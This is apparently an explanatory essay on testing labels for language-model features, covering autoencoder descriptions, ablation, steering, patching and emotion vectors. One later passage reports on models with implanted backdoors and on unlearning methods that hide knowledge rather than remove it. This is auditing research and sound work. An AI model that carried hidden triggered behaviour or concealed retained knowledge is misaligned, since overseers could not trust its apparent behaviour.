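The Alignment Forum post tested how well an NLA can reconstruct when its descriptions are false. It trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, one on Claude's normal summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The second NLA's final reconstruction score was 0.68, almost as good as the first's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while reconstruction improved.

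The false descriptions still contained useful clues. They usually quoted the last word of the text correctly and were often about roughly the right topic. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The experiment used one small model and far less data than Anthropic's, so larger NLAs may produce fewer false descriptions. But it shows that an NLA can get a high reconstruction score even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

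Training did remove some errors. Another experiment added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The NLA dropped the sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. Training would not remove a false claim for this reason if the claim helped reconstruction.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that it contradicted. Applying this reward near the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the autoencoder learned to write vaguely and hedge, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

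They also found that descriptions can reveal information the model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. With more training, however, descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

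Another of their tests comes closer to testing a functional label. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside one of the wrong answers, then tested whether the descriptions could reveal if the mark had caused a mistake. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the mark. To find out which mistakes the mark had caused, they had to remove it and see whether Qwen changed its answer.

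## Experiments that switch units off or turn them up

Removing the misleading mark changed the model's input, whereas ablation, steering and patching change a feature inside the model. These three methods test different things, and each can give misleading results.

### What each intervention tests

Let *h* be the model's activations at one layer and token, *d* a feature's direction scaled to length one, and *f* the feature's activation. Ablation replaces *f* with a neutral value *f*₀, such as zero:

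$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (f - f_0)\,d$$

If switching off a feature makes a behaviour disappear, the feature was necessary for that behaviour under the tested conditions. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that another feature might compensate on different inputs.

As before, steering adds *c* times the direction to *h*. If this produces the behaviour, the added activity was sufficient for it in that context, but the model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way.

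Patching copies the activation along the direction from input A into a run on input B:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (d \cdot h_A - d \cdot h_B)\,d$$

This experiment tests whether the direction carries the difference between the two inputs, so the inputs should differ in only one respect. "How do I pick my own lock?" and "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" are a reasonable pair.

Suppose researchers label a feature "harmful request" and think the feature makes a chatbot refuse. The table gives invented results for refusal, an unrelated behaviour and a random direction.

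| Measurement | No intervention | Feature | Random direction of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: refuses harmful requests | 90% | 40% | 87% |
| Ablation: solves arithmetic problems | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Steering: refuses harmless requests | 2% | 70% | 4% |
| Steering: solves arithmetic problems | 80% | 52% | 77% |

The ablation results support the label. Refusals fall by 50 percentage points, compared with 3 for the random direction, and arithmetic barely changes. Steering also has a large effect on refusals, but it lowers arithmetic performance by 28 points. The model may be refusing to do the arithmetic, which would fit the label, or its answers may have become garbled. The researchers would have to read the answers to find out.

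The random control must change the activations by the same amount as the real intervention. For ablation, this means subtracting a random vector as long as the one the ablation removed. Ablating a random direction instead would change the activations too little, because in a layer of 4,096 neurons, their component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of their length.

For patching, Zhao recommends measuring the model's preference for one answer over another, because the probability of a single answer is often less informative. If *m* is that preference, the normalised patch score is

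$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B}$$

Suppose the preference for refusing is 4 for the neighbour's lock and −2 for one's own. If patching the feature from the first question into the second raises the preference to 2.5, the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A random change of equal length that raised it only to −1.9 would score about 0.02. The score can also exceed 1, if a patch raises the preference above 4, or fall below 0, if it lowers the preference below −2.

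### Damage, correlation and unnatural activations

The arithmetic rows in the table test for general damage. If a feature is needed to produce any coherent text, ablating it will reduce refusals along with everything else. One unrelated task is a minimal check, since the model might still do arithmetic but lose the ability to follow instructions.

An intervention can also affect features correlated with the one the researchers meant to change. Suppose two directions of length one overlap, with *d*₁ · *d*₂ = 0.6. Steering with a strength of 10 along the first then raises the activation along the second by 6, and either change could have caused the result. Researchers can separate the two effects by steering only along the part of each direction that is perpendicular to the other.

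Another problem is that interventions can create activations that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this with simple geometry. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons all lie within a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each value is normal on its own.

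Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, moved real models' activations away from their normal distribution. They also point to experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

Such a change is harmless if later layers are unaffected by the unusual part. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that normal inputs don't use, or alters behaviour that nobody is testing. How much this matters depends on the claim. A developer who only wants more refusals may not care how steering produces them, but the mechanism matters to a researcher who says that the feature explains ordinary refusals.

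### A patch that awakens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can appear to find a feature that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output *y* through three units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Unit 3 copies the input to the output.

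Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally adds 2 to each of those units and leaves unit 3 unchanged. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received a 5. The patch takes its information about the input from unit 1 and changes the output through unit 2, although neither unit normally carries the signal to the output.

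Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They had the model complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". GPT-2 appears to find it partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching in that information from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should push the model towards the wrong name.

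The researchers looked for a direction using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. They searched one layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% meant no preference remained.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
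|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer that contains it slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Most of the direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. Both results suggest that the patch activated a dormant pathway. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without that direction's disconnected part. The residual stream direction is therefore a much better candidate for one that GPT-2 really uses.

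### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects genuine directions. When they removed the disconnected part of unit 3's direction in the toy network, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

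That result depends on the length of the vector left after the removal, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling the vector to that length gives patched activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this layer affects the output. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say that its distinction between genuine and dormant directions is artificial, since rotating the coordinates can swap them.

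Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they think DAS failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection by noting that several components usually share a task. GPT-2's average preference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and reducing that preference by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial change, even though the right name would still be more likely. The 4.2% figure counts against the claim that the direction controls the answer, but it doesn't explain why the effect mostly vanished without the disconnected part.

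Neither side could be certain which pathways GPT-2 used. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After an intervention succeeded, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the success had depended on them.

On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. DAS readily uses such shortcuts because it searches for whatever direction works best. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search cut the share of successes that came mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

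On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far patched activations are from normal ones did worse than chance at detecting this problem, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes were enough to trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

A test of later layers worked better. It keeps each neuron in those layers within its normal range for the model's answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range.

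This is reassuring, but the test missed almost all successes that depended on planted pathways when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% when individual neurons left their normal range. There was also a possible exception in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's few successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the most obvious directions.

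### When removing a part changes nothing

A negative result can mislead because later layers may compensate for the ablated component. Suppose a component normally adds 3 to the model's score for the right answer. When researchers ablate it, a later component that usually contributes little adds 2.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so the ablated component seems to contribute a sixth of its normal amount. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported this kind of compensation in large language models.

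Researchers can remedy this by holding later components at their normal activations during the ablation, so that they can't respond. In the example, the preference would then fall by the full 3. Holding components fixed creates another combination of activations that the model may never produce, so it also helps to ablate both components together and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Defenders of mirror neurons similarly argued that other brain areas could make up for a damaged one. Compensation is a good reason not to abandon a label after one ablation fails to have the predicted effect, but researchers could use it to explain away any such failure. The explanation becomes testable once they specify which component takes over.

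A failed patch is ambiguous for other reasons too. Zhao points out that the copied activation may not fit the rest of the new input, or that the behaviour may depend on several directions that researchers would need to patch at the same time.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Even a clean, repeatable ablation can suggest the wrong label. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the processor in an early Atari games console. They used an exact simulation of the processor and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

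"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed a processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might well call one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" because only that game needs it to start.

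The causal effect is real, since the processor has no random noise and *Donkey Kong* will not start without that transistor. But Jonas and Kording call the label "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that any program can use.

Suppose the transistor helps carry a one when the processor adds two numbers, and of the games tested, only *Donkey Kong* needs that step to start. A payroll program that also needed the step would fail without the transistor. The label "carries a one" correctly implies this, while "*Donkey Kong* transistor" implies that the program would run normally. In Cummins's terms, the experiment found something the system can't do without the transistor, but gave no analysis of how the transistor helps the system do it.

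Testing more games would have exposed the mistake, but might not have revealed the right label. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. A game combines so many operations that its failure doesn't show which one a transistor performs. The 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped all three games are just as hard to label, because each could have a specific job that every game requires.

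### "Hallucination neurons"

Answering a trivia question also combines many operations, including reading, recalling facts and deciding whether to answer. In 2025 Gao and colleagues claimed that a tiny share of a language model's neurons predict and influence hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim in Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

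The models answered each general trivia, biomedical and web-search question ten times. The researchers kept only the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart using the activity of 348,160 neurons. Training penalised the probe for using many neurons, so it used only two to nine for each combination of model and question set. Gemma's probes scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on general trivia and 0.63 on web searches, where 0.5 is chance.

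A good probe may still pick its neurons almost arbitrarily. If two neurons rise and fall together, the probe can use either, and the penalty makes it more likely to drop one. Cavus and colleagues therefore proposed five diagnostics. For two of these, they measured the overlap between two sets of neurons by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result for Gemma |
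|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons the probe left out | Over about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with one | 19 of 22, or 86% |
| Overlap when the probe is retrained on resampled data | Average below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement with a probe that spreads weight over correlated neurons | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Effect of switching the neurons off, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold | Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons |
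| Overlap between question sets and models | Average at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between question sets |

The first three results are strong evidence against the claim that hallucination happens in these particular neurons. The probe would have worked nearly as well with many others. The thresholds are rough guidelines, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, but most of the results miss them by a wide margin.

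They interpret the fourth result more favourably, concluding that the neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. Gemma's accuracy on trivia was 49.6% normally, 47.2% with the selected neurons off and 48.2% with random neurons off. The 2.4-point drop from switching off the selected neurons was statistically significant compared with no intervention, but switching off random neurons caused a drop more than half as large. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones raised it by 1.8. These figures are weak evidence for an effect specific to the selected neurons.

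The direction of the effect also fits the label poorly. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy, though we might expect it to raise accuracy if they caused hallucinations. Doubling their activity lowered accuracy slightly as well. Because the scoring rules counted refusals as wrong, lower accuracy may mean that the model admitted ignorance more often, made more mistakes or suffered general damage. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the model's other abilities, and they call doing so the most important next step.

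The fifth diagnostic gave a mixed result. The probes for general and biomedical questions shared four neurons, which would almost never happen by chance among 348,160 neurons. The probes for general and web questions shared one, and those for biomedical and web questions shared none. One neuron in layer 16 recurred in MedGemma.

Every probe also scored above chance on the other question sets, even when the probes trained on the two sets had no neurons in common. Gemma therefore seems to have a general signal that predicts wrong answers and is spread across many correlated neurons. "Predicts wrong answers" is a fair response label for a selected set of neurons, but "hallucination neurons" suggests a more specific location and a clearer causal role than the experiments support.

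### Claims beyond the tested prompts

Joshi and colleagues classify claims like these with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. For refusals, the claims would be:

- **Association:** certain activations predict whether the model refuses.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses on the tested prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

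Ablation, steering and patching usually support the middle claim. A successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to shift the model's behaviour on average. It doesn't show that the component is necessary or that changing another component wouldn't have the same effect. Steering identifies what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", which may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

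Published descriptions often claim more than these experiments show. In the claims that the pilot review flagged, researchers had most often patched or ablated something and then described what it "encodes" or called it "the circuit". The review flagged 53.5% of claims, or 47% excluding those flagged only for such conventional wording. Both figures are approximate because language models classified the claims and people checked only some of them.

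Even the counterfactual claim covers only one prompt. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and steering directions that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. To extend a result to new prompts, researchers need a reason to think the relevant part of the model works the same way on them.

Suppose researchers have ablated the "harmful request" feature only on direct questions, and a user hides the same request in a play. The earlier ablations support a prediction about the play only if the model still uses the feature to decide whether to refuse. The researchers can check whether the feature is active on such scripts, then ablate it on scripts that the model normally refuses. If the model still refuses and no backup mechanism explains why, the researchers need to limit the label to direct questions.

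## Comparisons of activation labels with causal effects

A researcher who names a feature "harmful request" after the inputs that activate it will probably expect ablating it to reduce refusals. Several groups have tested such expectations by labelling features from their activations and then changing them.

### Labels for GPT-2's neurons

Jing Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project, and first checked how well the labels described the neurons' activity. On average, the labels missed half of the words and phrases that activated the neurons (a recall of 0.50). Their precision was 0.64, as mentioned earlier, because they also covered words that left the neurons inactive. For example, one neuron labeled "days of the week"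 was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

OpenAI's scores missed such errors because each used only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that the five random passages include one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

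The mistake would therefore go unnoticed about 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, labels with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores were in a narrow range near the top.

Huang and colleagues then tested the labels by activation patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

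They also patched groups of neurons, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked a layer's neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activations followed the relevant words in the test sentences. They then patched a growing share of neurons from the top of each ranking. Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by the third ranking had far more effect than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

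The experiment shows that a short label based on a few strong examples loses much of the information in the activations. It doesn't show that activations are a poor guide to effects, because the third ranking also relied only on activations. However, that ranking had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves, and even its best groups contained hundreds of neurons. The failure of single neurons may also be due more to how GPT-2 XL spreads information than to the labels. Shone and Dunlap found that making newer models get a fact wrong also usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a label can be relevant even if its neuron has little effect alone.

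### Describing a feature by what it promotes

If labels based on inputs predict effects poorly, researchers can describe the effects directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to do this. The first uses the weights *u* with which a language model turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token *v*. Multiplying them by the feature's direction *d* gives the amount that the feature adds to each token's score:

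$$s_v = u_v \cdot d$$

The second way is to steer with the feature and see which scores rise. If *z* is the score that the model gives a token when its activations are *h*, the change is

$$\Delta_v = z_v(h + c\,d) - z_v(h)$$

In both cases, a language model turns the tokens with the highest values into a description. The first method takes little compute because it runs on no text, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature. The second includes those layers, but its result depends on the prompts and on the strength *c*.

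Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of features on the inputs that activate a feature and on the text a model writes when someone steers it with that feature. Descriptions based on outputs captured the feature's effects better than the usual labels did, and combining the methods gave the best results on both tests. Output-based descriptions were often more abstract than input-based ones, and together they sometimes suggested a meaning that neither gave alone. The team also used output descriptions to find inputs that activate features that had seemed never to be active. This could help with the many inactive features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet.

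### Features that detect and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which have a clear pattern of activation but no useful effect when steered, from output features, which have a clear effect but no obvious pattern of activation. It scores every feature on both properties and finds that few score highly on both.

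One input feature is strongly active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. When steered with it at high strength, the model repeated "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". Steering did not make the model write about primary things. The effect is fairly sensible for a network that predicts the next word, but the label "primary" would mislead anyone who wanted to steer with the feature. By contrast, steering with a feature that had an output score of 0.81 produced fluent, meaningful text at a suitable strength.

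The distinction matters in practice because developers had mostly chosen features for steering by what activates them. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, had found that SAE steering did worse than simple alternatives. When Arad and colleagues left out features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled examples. This is partly to be expected, since the output score comes from a small intervention and so resembles the steering it predicts. The score is still useful because calculating it takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

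More careful activation statistics don't remove the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined methods that pick the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour, and found across several tasks that the top-scoring features were not the best set for steering. One reason may be that an SAE often splits a concept among several features. Features with directions close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so selecting only the top-scoring features can leave out useful related ones.

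### Two "green" features

Describing both what activates a feature and what it promotes can still fail to identify which feature affects the answer to a given prompt. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked one of Anthropic's models for the colour of grass. Two features active on the prompt mostly responded to green in computer code and directly promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

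The two features influenced different later features. The first fed into features for the codes that web designers use to specify colours, and the second into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter if the question were about a colour code. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green and inhibited the first feature, its answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

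They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
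|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top-activating examples were barely better than guessing. Goel and colleagues had deliberately chosen groups that these examples would not distinguish, so the result doesn't show how useful the examples are for most features. That choice also explains why adding promoted words hardly helped. They describe the work as preliminary, and ten groups are too few to be confident about the smaller differences. The colour code result is more persuasive, because the researchers used the later features to predict a new effect and then found it.

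### The steering grid

The same feature can have different effects when steered at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen object that researchers usually check a label by steering with a single feature at a single strength. They instead propose a grid whose columns are a range of positive and negative strengths and whose rows are three conditions: the feature alone, several features together, and random directions that change the model's activations by a similar amount.

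Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. The feature was most active on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at every push strength. If the label described the feature's effect, a negative push should have removed disclaimers and a positive one should have kept or added them.

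The table compares this feature with two others. For the other two, the researchers measured how often answers to six general prompts contained words such as "consciousness" and "meaning".

| Feature's label and measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
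| "Metaphysical questions": answers with philosophical words | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher instead and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The second feature had a much simpler effect, making philosophical words more common as the strength rose, apart from a small drop at the end. With the third feature, the measured behaviour also rose and fell, but at +1000 nearly 89% of the model's answers were broken text, such as one word repeated over and over. A fall in the measured behaviour is therefore evidence of a second effect only if the model is still writing sensibly.

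By that standard, the first feature is a doubtful case too. A common automatic check found no broken answers at +500, but it detects only very short answers and immediate repetition of words or characters, so it misses text that repeats whole phrases. Vocabulary range had fallen to 46% of its normal level, and only 12 of the 96 answers passed a stricter check for varied wording and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

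A feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave a cleaner result. Its label was also about AI disclaimers, as well as comparisons between AI and people. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written largely as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but these figures imply that most answers had both. One could have predicted from the label that a negative push would reduce disclaimers, but not that it would produce the "we".

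### Activation regimes and causal axes

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that "AI self-disclaimer" names an activation regime, not a causal axis. The regime is the range of situations and activation levels in which the feature is normally active. The causal axis is everything that changes as someone pushes the model's activations along the feature's direction, including at strengths that ordinary text may never produce. A label based on normal activity can therefore describe the regime correctly but miss some of these changes.

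Which of these a researcher needs depends on what the label is for. Someone who plans to steer a model at +500 needs to know about the contemplative voice, but someone studying how the model normally comes to write disclaimers may not, because the voice could be an artefact of steering. A better test for the second researcher would be to remove the feature's normal activation on questions about the model itself and see whether disclaimers become rarer.

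The labels also came from a fairly narrow set of answers the researchers generated themselves, so a wider search might have shown that contemplation also activates the feature. These cases also don't establish how often labels are incomplete in this way. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with 12,000 generated texts and confirmed no further examples. They don't treat this as evidence that such features are rare, because Qwen's text broke down at the strengths that changed its style, and their rule could not have detected the first example either.

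### Matching the size of the change

The other rows of the grid test combinations of features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the directions of three Qwen features, which they had labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", and steered with the sum. Each direction has length one, and the overlaps between pairs are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of the sum is

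$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

A strength of −500 on all three together therefore changes the activations about as much as −955 on one. Comparing conditions at equal strength would mix the effect of combining features with that of a larger change, so the researchers compared conditions that distorted the activations by similar amounts.

Pushing all three features down sometimes had a strange effect on practical tasks. For example, the model wrote a tomato soup recipe that kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the details.

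| Condition | Strength | Length of activations compared with normal | Answers with such codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | −500 | 1.50 times | 7 of 72 |
| "Philosophy of mind" alone | −1000 | 1.57 times | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | −1000 | 1.58 times | 6 of 2,400 |

Five other sets of three features, matched for the length of their sum, produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways. This is good evidence that the codes depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. The evidence that combining the features matters is weaker, because seven answers are not many and the uncertainty ranges for the three features together and the single feature overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing three features down together broke 20.8% of answers to practical prompts, compared with 12.5% for one feature at a matched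 size and none for random directions. The first two figures are too close to tell apart with samples of 24.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further and say that the three Qwen features are "jointly necessary for grounded composition", meaning that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content. The experiment doesn't establish this. They chose these features for being more active on introspective answers than on practical ones such as recipes. If a feature is nearly inactive on a recipe, removing its contribution should change very little, but a push of −500 may put the model in a state it never enters by itself. Setting the three features to zero while the model writes a recipe would test more directly whether it needs them.

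### Choosing neurons by both kinds of evidence

Shone and Dunlap tested whether people can use descriptions of neurons' inputs and outputs together to choose neurons for practical tasks. For each neuron, they had its top-activating passages, an automated description of its activity, and a J-lens reading of what it adds to the model's output. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search used this information to pick neurons for a given topic, without labelled examples or further training.

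The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The gap in detection is unsurprising, because a classifier can learn from those examples how to separate harmful text from harmless text, while the neurons developed to help the model predict text.

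These results are much more encouraging than those for GPT-2 XL, but the two experiments tested different things. Huang and colleagues tested whether existing labels identified neurons that the model uses for a task. Shone and Dunlap could search for the neurons best suited to a topic and didn't need the labels on the other neurons to be accurate. Their success at steering also doesn't show what the chosen neurons normally cause.

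The researchers came closer to studying normal causes when they compared models before and after extra training. Some of these models had deliberately implanted faults, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The researchers looked for neurons that had changed and found that training tended to reuse functions the neurons already had. This helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

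They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled a backdoor. A model like this may fail every question about a topic even though it still contains the facts. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from its answers alone that the knowledge was gone, or to expect it to answer just because it contains traces of the knowledge.

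### Labels with two parts

An obvious response to these findings is to give each feature a two-part label, "responds to X, promotes Y". The table gives such labels for five components.

| Component | Responds to | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet | Mistakes in programs | Error messages |
| "Primary" feature | The word "primary" | "School" |
| "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | Questions about a password cracker and the fourth Gospel | "John" |
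| First "green" feature | Green, mostly in code | Words related to green |
| Second "green" feature | Green, mostly in code | Words related to green |

For the code-error feature, the two parts of the label (what activates the feature and what the feature causes) concern the same subject, so someone who knew only the first could have reasonably guessed the second. Features like this are the easiest to label. The "primary" feature responds to one thing and promotes the likely next word, so its two parts differ even though the feature makes sense. For the "John" neuron, only the second part shows what the inputs have in common. A developer can also use a two-part label to judge whether a feature is more suitable for monitoring, which depends on the first part, or for steering, which depends on the second.

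The drawback is that each part of the label needs its own tests, and the second part, what the feature promotes, is harder to state briefly. What a feature promotes can change with how strongly researchers push it, as the disclaimer features show, so "promotes Y" is incomplete without the range of strengths tested. A list of promoted words also works better for features that act directly on the next word than for features that act through several later layers. To describe the latter, researchers also have to trace the later features, which takes more work and makes the label longer.

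Two-part labels can also suggest an untested connection. "Responds to green, promotes green" sounds like an explanation of why a model says that grass is green. But the two "green" features share that label, and only one of them affected the answer. The researchers had to inhibit each feature on that question to find out which one, and the result was different for another question.

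## Emotion and deception features in language models

Calling a feature "desperate" implies more than saying it "responds to green, promotes green". Everyone has some idea of how desperate people behave, so the label implies predictions that may not have been tested. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested many of these predictions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They combined most of the kinds of evidence that other researchers have used separately.

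### Emotion vectors from stories

The team had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in total. The team told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In one "desperate" story, a man calls out shared memories to a woman who says she doesn't know him, while a security guard leads him away.

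The researchers then averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear. If *m* with subscript *e* is the average for emotion *e*, and *m̄* is the average across all the emotions, the raw vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \bar m$$

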